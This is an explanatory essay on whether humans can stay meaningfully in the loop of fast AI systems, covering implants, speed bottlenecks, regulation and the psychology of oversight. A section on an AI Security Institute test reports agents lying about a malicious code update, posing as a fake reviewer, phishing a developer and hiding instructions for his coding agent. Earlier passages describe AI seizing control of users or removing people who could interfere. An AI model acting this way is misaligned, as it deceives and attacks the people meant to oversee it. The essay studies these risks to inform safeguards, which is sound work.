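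Even a large gain would not last if AI kept getting faster. niplav points out that if implants made supervisors twice as effective, the advantage would vanish once the AI became twice as fast or twice as capable. If AI doubled its speed every year, a twofold gain would last one year and a thousandfold gain ten. The implants could also help people who build more powerful AI as much as those trying to make it safe, in which case there would be no net gain in safety. niplav accepts that enough extra speed might change what people can do, as writing did, and is now slightly more favourable to the research. A temporary gain can matter if people use the extra time to solve problems that would otherwise go unsolved, but it is much less than Buterin wants, which is to keep people in charge permanently.

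### An AI that can write to the brain

Musk's version of merging needs a device that can write to the brain, because the AI's ideas must reach the person's mind directly, not through a screen, if they are to feel like the person's own. This would be the most extreme hybrid arrangement. Baum and Laux worried about a clinician who had slowly come to think in a monitoring system's terms, but that clinician could still tell the system's alerts from their own hunches. Someone who experiences the AI's answer as their own idea cannot tell the two apart, and so cannot check the answer against their own judgement.

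The danger is greater if the AI is misaligned. niplav argues that an AI with write access to the brain could take control of its user and make them copy it onto other computers. Limiting the AI to a few signals in one region might not prevent this, because the brain's regions are closely connected. People evolved some defences against manipulation by speech because they lived among others who were trying to persuade them, but they have had no reason to evolve any against signals sent directly to their neurons.

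The obvious remedy is a device that only reads from the brain. Altman leans this way, telling reporters that he "would definitely not sew something to my brain" and saying, "Maybe I want read-only" (eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*). niplav agrees that this would rule out direct takeover, though the AI would still learn about human psychology faster. A read-only device would also rule out the merge that Musk described, since people would still have to take in the AI's replies through their eyes and ears. Its remaining uses would be to help with alignment and to let people give commands faster.

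A device that only reads brain signals can still attribute to someone a command they didn't intend. Brain signals are noisy, so decoders combine them with a guess about what the person probably means, and OpenAI expects AI to interpret people's intent from "limited and noisy signals". Suppose the signals favour "stop" by two to one, but the AI's model of the user, based on past behaviour, favours "go" by ten to one. Combining the two gives odds of five to one for "go", so the system goes ahead. This is usually the right way to decode a routine sentence, but it is dangerous for an approval, because the system would be relying on its own prediction of consent when the person was trying to withhold it. A safer design would leave the prediction out for consequential commands, or ask for a separate confirmation, though it would be somewhat slower.

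niplav argues that an AI pursuing its own goals as hard as it can would try to get rid of anyone able to interfere with them, so merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or does not pursue goals in this way. The off-switch game offers a partial answer, because a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. But alignment aid is meant to reduce that uncertainty, so an AI with excellent data from people's brains might understand them better and see less need to let them intervene. Developers who want both alignment aid and human control would have to secure that control in a way that does not depend on the AI's uncertainty.

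If the technology succeeded, it might put only a few people in charge. niplav thinks efforts to give people superhuman intelligence would most likely begin with a small group, who might be unable to cope with what they learned or be corrupted by power. Buterin fears concentrated power as much as he fears rogue AI, so he would presumably want the devices to spread widely and early, which is difficult for anything that requires brain surgery.

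### The bird and the aeroplane

Wiblin raised a further objection with Buterin on 80,000 Hours. He argued that an AI that can redesign itself would do better without a human brain attached, just as an aircraft meant to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would only be slowed down if it were built around a bird. In his view, the competition that pushed companies and countries to adopt AI would also push them to remove the human part. Preventing this would require a ban on AI that runs without people, which Wiblin said would be hard to achieve.

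Buterin replied that flight is an easy goal to specify, while intelligence involves dealing with other people, which human brains evolved to do. He added that developers already build the aeroplane around the bird when they train AI on text and video that people made. Such training shows that human minds contain something useful to AI, but an AI that has learned from the recordings may no longer need a living person. Buterin accepted that competition might eventually remove the human part.

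If a ban is what keeps people involved, it could do so without implants, by requiring an AI to wait for people using keyboards. The best argument for implants is that they might make the ban easier to keep. Suppose a company could earn 100 times as much by breaking the ban when its staff use keyboards, but only twice as much when they use implants. With implants, it would have less reason to cheat, and a country that obeyed the ban would fall behind more slowly. This depends on implants closing most of the speed gap between people and AI, which they have not begun to do at around 10 bits per second.

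## Are people too slow to stay in the system?

How much a slow person holds back a fast machine depends on how much of the work the person keeps. Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which they use to estimate how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it. Take a job that used to last one unit of time. People keep a share h of it, which goes no faster than before, and AI does the remaining 1 − h at s times the old speed. The job now lasts h + (1 − h)/s, so the whole speeds up by:

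1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose people keep 5 per cent of the original work, for example by reading and approving every step, and AI does the rest 1,000 times faster. The job then takes 0.05 + 0.00095 = 0.05095 of its original time, so it is about 19.6 times faster. People account for 98 per cent of the remaining time, so even an infinitely fast AI could not make the job more than 20 times faster.

Keeping a person in the system also sacrifices more speed as the AI gets faster. If the AI is ten times faster than people, handing it the last 5 per cent of the work raises the overall speedup from about 7 times to 10. If it is 1,000 times faster, handing over the same share raises the speedup from about 20 times to 1,000.

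### Reviewing less

The human share shrinks if people review only some of the steps. Suppose the job has 1,000 steps and reviewing all of them accounts for the 5 per cent:

| What people review | Overall gain in speed |
|---|---|
| Every step | 20-fold |
| The 20 riskiest steps, spending ten times as long on each | 91-fold |
| One step in ten, at random | 168-fold |
| One step in 100, at random | 690-fold |

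Random sampling is good at finding recurring faults. If a fault affects 50 steps, a one-in-ten sample will miss it only about once in 200 jobs. But the same sample will miss a single disastrous step nine times in ten. Reviewing the riskiest steps gives better protection against disasters and still lets the job run more than four times as fast as full review, provided someone can tell beforehand which steps those are.

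Hiring more reviewers helps with separate cases, such as loan applications, because 50 people can read 50 applications at once. It doesn't help when each step depends on the answer to the one before.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but people rearrange their work when part of it becomes faster. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the case of a researcher who used to spend half their time coding and now produces eight times as much code. If the other half of the work were a strict bottleneck, the researcher would gain less than twofold and would have no use for so much code. If extra code can partly replace other work, the gain is about 2.8-fold (METR, 2026). It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and some of the extra code may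 just be wordier. A compulsory approval is still a strict bottleneck, because no other work can replace it.

### Tools that become agents

If a firm keeps its reviewers and runs 20 times faster than before, while a rival drops them and runs 1,000 times faster, the first firm may have to drop its reviewers too or lose its customers. Armies face a harsher version of this choice. The Straits Times describes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, shrinking from hours to minutes or even seconds, which leaves an officer little time to decide. Schulman, who proposed making AI ask before consequential actions, expects similar pressure on governments.

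Gwern made an early version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only supplies information. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who decides where to go. Some researchers had hoped that powerful AI could stay like this, but Gwern replied that users want to reach their destination and will prefer a system that drives them there to one that only gives directions. In fast trading, if a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast while that person remains involved, and no profitable firm can accept that limit.

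Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. An AI that can choose its own data, run its own experiments and decide how long to think should get more from the same computing power. An agent can also act like a tool by only giving answers, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

The popularity of coding agents and experienced users' habit of letting them run on automatic approval both fit Gwern's prediction. But the argument from learning supports the prediction less strongly than the economic one does, because a developer could let an AI choose its own training examples without giving it authority to move money or launch a missile. The pressure to remove people from decisions in the outside world comes mainly from competition. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow this down or even stop it in places, but expects the pressure to remain.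 The American military used to insist that it would never use fully autonomous weapons. By 2019, according to Gwern, Pentagon papers were discussing weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

Competition can push everyone towards a result that nobody wants. Suppose two firms each earn 3 if both keep their reviewers. If both remove them, each earns only 1, because neither gets ahead and both have more accidents. If just one removes them, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Each firm therefore earns 1 more by removing its reviewers, whatever the other does, so both remove them and earn 1 each instead of 3.

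### Twice as fast, with people still there

AI companies are now under this pressure in their own research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this estimate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

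The estimate could be too high because it relies heavily on an index of tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

METR measured how much faster research had become, not what Anthropic would gain by removing people. METR, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes the speedup mainly to AI assisting people rather than working autonomously. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised the report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic therefore doubled its pace with people still in the system, as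 supporters of co-improvement would hope.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what might be holding Anthropic back. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, which METR considered very weak evidence. But if AI did make part of the work 12 times faster and the company's overall pace only doubled, about 45 per cent of the original work had not sped up at all. Some of that could be people making decisions, and some could be experiments waiting for computers. The polls don't show how much is due to each, and only slow human decisions would give Anthropic a reason to remove anyone.

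Still, METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, and no clear obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. The redactions are a sign of the competition. McCandlish defended them partly by arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

### Where waiting costs little

Speed multiplies losses as well as profits. Suppose an AI earns $100 per decision, but one decision in 10,000 causes an accident costing $2 million. Accidents then cost $200 per decision on average, so the firm loses $100 each time, and a faster AI bankrupts it sooner. A reviewer who prevents 90 per cent of the accidents cuts their cost to $20 per decision, which leaves $80 per decision to cover the reviewer's wages. Gwern mentions the real case of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated trading went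 wrong and ran up losses before people could find the problem.

This protects the public only if the firm pays for its accidents. If nine-tenths of the damage falls on other people, the unreviewed AI earns the firm $80 per decision, and the firm again has a reason to choose speed. Firms would therefore keep more reviewers if the law made them liable for the full damage, at least where a court could establish the damage and the firm could afford to pay, though neither is likely after a catastrophe.

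People can also set limits beforehand, which influence a system without making it wait. A trading firm can program its system to stop once it has lost $1 million in a day. Nobody has to approve the trades, so the limit adds nothing to h. Baum and Laux hope that limits like this will work for agents too fast for anyone to watch, but speed makes the limits go out of date sooner. If a system ran at 1,000 times the old pace, it would do more than 80 years of work between a committee's monthly revisions of its limits. It would be better to schedule revisions by how much the system has done or changed than by the calendar, although frequent revisions would bring back some of the delay.

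In other fields, people may not be the slowest part. Suppose 40 per cent of the time needed to develop a drug goes on physical tests that AI can't speed up, 5 per cent goes on human review, and AI does everything else 1,000 times faster. The whole process becomes about 2.2 times faster. Giving the review to AI as well would raise that to 2.5, so a rival without reviewers would be only about 12 per cent faster. The rival would gain nothing if the reviewers could work while the tests were running. Scientists already report that delays have moved to physical experiments, but also to checking, which is partly human work.

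Better simulations could replace some of these tests, and trading and hacking need hardly any. AI research is also slowed by the computing time its experiments require, but METR found no evidence that this would prevent further progress over the next year. This reply therefore gives little reassurance about AI research, the field where people worry most about losing human control.

### Agreeing to wait

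Where waiting does put a firm at a disadvantage, an agreement that also binds its rivals can remove it. In the two-firm example, each firm gains 1 by dropping its reviewers, so any penalty above 1 makes it better to keep them. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the penalty has to be above 4. Inspectors would also need to check that the reviewers were doing more than signing forms.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a similar agreement, which would limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. In 2026, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, even though this hurt its competitive position. It called for shared standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind.

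That same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry to slow down. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI building AI. One possible limit is a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model may help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

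Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while the proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months. Either would give people time to test the new model, but neither would require anyone to judge anything, and the company could keep using its previous model for research in the meantime.

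Waiting also delays AI's benefits, even if everyone waits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The American proposals closest to a binding limit are not yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress as of 4 December. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim thinks this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The MONITOR Act would require approval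 before a company released an advanced model, which could delay the release without slowing the research. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Anthropic kept up the pace that METR estimated, it would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in three years at the earlier rate. CAISI would also need far more staff to enforce such limits, since its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)).

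An American law would not bind developers elsewhere. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that people must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign it at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good.

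The first guardrail describes a human on the loop. None of the four guardrails limits how fast AI may improve, so countries could sign a compact on these terms and keep racing to improve it. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards, which may be more specific, before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham acknowledged that the world can't wait for the 2027 summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

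The G20 has a record of reaching agreements about AI, but not of enforcing them. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports that 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 never describe AI as a race, even those written during a pandemic and a war. The AI principles the group adopted in 2019 are explicitly non-binding. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, writing in September that AI needs only a strong and smart president. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

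## Can adding people make a system less safe?

Adding a person to an AI system can leave the public worse off if a company drops other precautions because somebody is supposed to be checking. If the company keeps those precautions, a person who adds nothing wastes only time and wages. Laws and international agreements that keep people in AI systems assume that a person makes the system safer.

Suppose an AI makes ten harmful decisions in every 10,000, and an automatic block would stop six of them. The company decides against the block because it has a human reviewer, who caught five of every ten harmful decisions in a short trial. On long shifts, the reviewer catches only two. Eight harmful decisions now get through, whereas the block alone would have let through four.

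### When people stop checking

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The Straits Times mentions drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers, and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

Making people pay attention does not always prevent this. Trent Victor of Volvo Cars and colleagues (2018) describe three test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to step in. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the obstacle, even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's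 limits. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the obstacle but did not predict that the car would hit it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found something similar when people used a chatbot to solve puzzles. They call it cognitive surrender, which means that a person adopts the AI's answer as their own instead of working one out. Their three experiments used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think it costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

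In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to a random selection of questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. Those with access consulted it on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

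In another experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and immediately learned whether they were right. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly in these two experiments, whether or not they chose to consult the chatbot.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
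| Later experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored about 51 per cent if both kinds of question count equally, which is better than people working alone. But on the questions the chatbot got wrong, access to it lowered people's scores by 14 percentage points, and those are the questions on which an overseer is needed. An employer who looked only at the average would miss this and conclude that the chatbot had helped. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

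Rewards and feedback improved every score, but wrong advice still made people less accurate. Rewards and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points when people had no chatbot, but by only 15 when the chatbot was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points for people given rewards and feedback, compared with 12 for the others. These differences are rough estimates because each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

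Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from automation bias, which they consider narrower. Their experiments recorded people's answers and confidence but not how much they thought, so the results can't cleanly separate surrender from ordinary trust in a chatbot that is usually right. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. The stakes in the experiments were also tiny, and the participants were not trained overseers. But a working AI makes far fewer mistakes than the chatbot in the experiments did, which gives people even less reason to check. Spending longer checking doesn't necessarily help either, since the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them.

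People whose whole job is to judge AI output also take shortcuts. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts and grade its models' answers. *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a September report by 404 Media that several of them had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. If a company counts such grades as human judgement, its records will show human checks that never happened.

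### Skills that fade

Overseers also need to be able to do the work themselves, and they can lose that ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish clinics. These doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and their clinics had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The study compared examinations they did without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

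Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. Allowing for chance, the true drop could be as small as about 2 percentage points or as large as 10. If the whole difference reflects lost skill, then in roughly one patient in 17 the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

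That is a large effect for three months, but a heavier workload could also explain it. The clinics carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The researchers also did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

The study measured how well doctors work when the AI is switched off, which matters to a hospital that needs them as a backup. It did not measure how well they notice growths the AI misses while it is running. A doctor might lose some unaided skill and still do better overall with the AI than before. But when a reviewer's purpose is to catch the AI's errors, any loss of independent skill weakens the check during everyday use as well as when the system fails.

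Baum and Laux connect this problem to what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Automation leaves people with the harder parts of a job while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. It also gives them the monitoring role that Fitts and the other psychologists distrusted. Airlines, which have decades of experience with this, train pilots in how each automatic mode can fail and encourage them to sometimes fly by hand.

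### Reassurance and blame

An organisation may gain from having a human reviewer even if the reviewer has no effect on decisions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. It defines humanwashing as describing a system in the best possible light by mentioning a human, without saying what the human does or disclosing the system's drawbacks.

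European law has given companies a reason to add employees who merely approve the software's decisions. Some rights under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, apply only if a decision is based "solely on automated processing". If a lender has an employee sign whatever the software recommends, it can argue that the decision was not solely automated, and the applicant may lose protection without gaining a real review. A proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded many systems in which a human played a role. Courts can limit such tactics. Baum and Laux note that the EU's highest court, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

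Governments make similar assumptions about their own software. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that the policies expect people to do things the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and that the policies help agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

Wilson and colleagues accept that some systems contain real loops, such as robots that people supervise remotely, but they want writers to use the loop metaphor much more carefully. Information entering a decision system does not normally return to where it started. More careful wording would achieve little by itself, since even Baum and Laux's precise definition does not show that the person improves anything. Wilson and colleagues' more useful advice is to ask what effect the human is supposed to have and whether there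 is evidence of it.

The reviewer may also take the blame. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She wrote that the human in a complex automated system "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails.

A caseworker in a benefits office might have to approve 300 automated decisions in an eight-hour day, which allows 96 seconds for each. If the software gets one case in 100 wrong and the caseworker catches one of the three daily mistakes, they still approve the other two, which adds up to about 440 wrong decisions over a working year. When one of these causes a scandal, the office can dismiss the caseworker and keep the software and the workload, so the next caseworker will do no better. Blaming the person makes the system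 less safe because it removes the pressure to fix it.

Holding people responsible can still make them more careful. Participants in Shaw and Nave's study who were rewarded for being right rejected more bad advice, although they also received feedback. But they had no time limit and could solve the question they were given. A caseworker who has 96 seconds and can't see the applicant's file can't check much more carefully, whatever the penalty for a mistake.

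### When people are the danger

The researcher Wei Dai argued in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that people may have some of the same faults as the AI systems they are supposed to correct. Machine learning systems often fail in situations unlike those in their training, and on inputs designed to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of these problems.

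In Dai's account, even an AI that sincerely tries to help could cause such failures. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral understanding can't keep up, and their answers to new questions become almost random. It might offer them something far more addictive than social media. Or it might search for what people like best and find an option that appeals to a quirk in their judgement, along with a wrong but very persuasive moral argument for it. People would approve each of these steps, so asking for their approval would not prevent the failures.

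Dai's argument is a problem for anyone who defines a good outcome as one that people approve of. It is a weaker argument for leaving people out, since an AI that learned its values from people may have picked up the same faults and added others. It also gives people a reason to move slowly into unfamiliar situations and to avoid irreversible decisions while they are still working out what they think.

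Other people make a system less safe because they intend to misuse it. A system that reliably obeys whoever is in charge will also obey a dictator. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Until now, anyone seizing a country by force has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal has sometimes stopped the attempt. If AI systems could do that work, a head of state or the head of an AI company might be able to seize power with almost no human help. Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that no longer depend on people, and a coup of this kind could create such a state suddenly and on purpose.

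A human in the loop offers no protection if that human is the one seizing power. Protection depends on how many people can refuse and what each of them can order. Someone who can only stop an AI has much less power to abuse than someone who can direct it, though switching off a hospital's systems could also kill people. Designers could let several independent people block a consequential action while giving no single person the power to command it. They could also train an AI to refuse orders that help someone take power illegally, but the AI would then have to judge which orders are legitimate, and it may judge badly.

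### The student and the sabotaged update

People can also stop an AI from doing harm when other safeguards have failed, as happened in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. The institute gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and ran it 122 times across seven models. To see what the models could do, it had switched on internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

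In the most serious case, an agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by infecting myNetwork, a network-scanning program with public code. It proposed an update containing hidden code that would install malicious software. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, noticed and posted a warning. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student* reports that he was looking for projects to improve his CV after more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships.

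The agent replied that the update was harmless, altered the code and claimed the suspicious part was left over from private testing. It also created a second account, posing as a user who had reviewed the update and found it helpful. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI. SC Media (2026) reports that he began to doubt his conclusion after reading both accounts' replies. He then ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could not do damage, and used Claude to help evaluate it. The code was malicious, and the program's developer closed the request.

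The developer was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and the agent tried to get past this gate. Besides the fake reviewer, it sent the developer emails with malicious downloads to steal the login details that would let it approve the update itself. It also hid instructions in another of the developer's projects to manipulate the developer's AI coding agent. A requirement for human approval can therefore make the approver a target, and it can fail if the approver's passwords are stolen or their patience runs out.

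Demir did better than most of Shaw and Nave's participants. He had formed his own view before the agent argued with him, and he could test the code instead of relying on the agent's argument. He had no deadline, and the developer was free to refuse. But he was there by luck, and nobody had appointed him as a reviewer. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance" where a technical barrier would have been more reliable.

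People at the institute also helped cause the incident. They gave the agents internet access and did not revisit that decision as the models improved, they made a mistake in some prompts that made the task look impossible, and they did not set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. A general security alert caught it on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm and is checking its earlier tests for similar behaviour. One success cannot show how often people catch such attempts, because an attack that nobody noticed would not be counted.

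### What helps people check

One way to protect a person's independence is to have them record a judgement before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first, such as having them wait for the AI's advice. Of the 199 participants, those who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. Participants least liked the designs that helped them most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

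People can also become too attached to their own first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with the help of an AI. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first therefore makes people more independent but not necessarily more accurate. It suits cases where a missed error is much worse than a needless disagreement, especially if somebody else settles the disagreement.

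An independent judgement also needs evidence that the AI did not select or write. Demir got such evidence by running the code. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, people did better with search results and quotations than with the model's own verdict, at least until they had practised. Such evidence is harder to find when the AI controls the records. A manager who asks an agent whether it has deleted anything and then reads the agent's log has consulted the same source twice. A log that separate software keeps and the agent cannot edit would give the manager an independent check.

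A time limit reduced accuracy in another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on questions the chatbot got wrong fell from 20 to 12 per cent. Accuracy also fell among people who had no chatbot, from 47 to 33 per cent, so the limit damaged judgement in general. A company that wants real reviews has to decide how long a review takes and limit the number of cases to match, even if the AI could supply more.

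There is less direct evidence that reviewers need the authority to refuse, but the reason is clear. If a reviewer who approves everything meets the daily target and one who stops to investigate misses it, the company is rewarding approvals. Managers could check for this by recording how often each reviewer overrules the AI and whether those who do lose pay or miss promotions.

Practice with feedback had the most encouraging result among these experiments, though people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's study, people given rewards and immediate feedback rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20 per cent for people given neither. The researchers introduced rewards and feedback together, so we can't tell how much the feedback contributed, and the wider evidence on outcome feedback is tentative.

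In most jobs, people don't learn the right answer within seconds. Employers can create some feedback by planting known errors, as airport security does by inserting images of fictional weapons into luggage scans. If the benefits office planted three wrong decisions a day, the caseworker would see 60 in a month of 20 working days. If the caseworker caught 24 of them, the detection rate would be about 40 per cent, give or take 12 percentage points. The caseworker would get practice and the office would get evidence of how well the caseworker detects errors, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

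Baum and Laux suggest dividing oversight between people when a frontline worker can't be independent. One person would monitor individual decisions, another would look for patterns across many decisions, and a third would check that the organisation was following its own rules. They also recommend showing where the frontline worker's decisions differ from an independent benchmark. The arrangement helps only if the people further from the frontline have their own evidence. If all three rely on the AI's summary, they can all miss the same mistake in it.

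### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems "effectively" while the systems are in use. These include some systems used for hiring, credit and policing. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and, where appropriate, disregard, override or stop the system. The company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but most companies now have until December 2027, according to McClune.

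Article 14 is stricter than the data protection rule about "solely" automated decisions, which someone might satisfy by signing off carelessly. It covers the authority to refuse and part of the need for information, but it does not generally require people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Its closest requirement applies when AI identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two people must then normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

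Knowing about automation bias is also a weak remedy, since Volvo's drivers had clear instructions about their car's limits and more than a quarter still crashed. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Baum and Laux explain that a threshold would be hard to set because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough", and because how well oversight works depends on the technology, the person and the workplace together.

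In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Britain's parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The committee concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. This comes closer than Article 14 to requiring independent evidence and a separate judgement. The committee wants the change to strengthen Britain's existing data protection safeguards (Legal Cheek, *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights*, 2026). The proposals are recommendations and are not yet binding.

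Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. He also points out that other people matter besides the reviewer. Someone who was refused a benefit with the help of an AI may know facts that no reviewer has seen, such as that the system has confused them with a namesake. They can correct the mistake only if they learn that an AI was involved, get reasons they can understand and have somewhere to appeal. This human check does not depend on an employee staying alert, but it comes after the decision and will miss people who are too ill or busy to complain.

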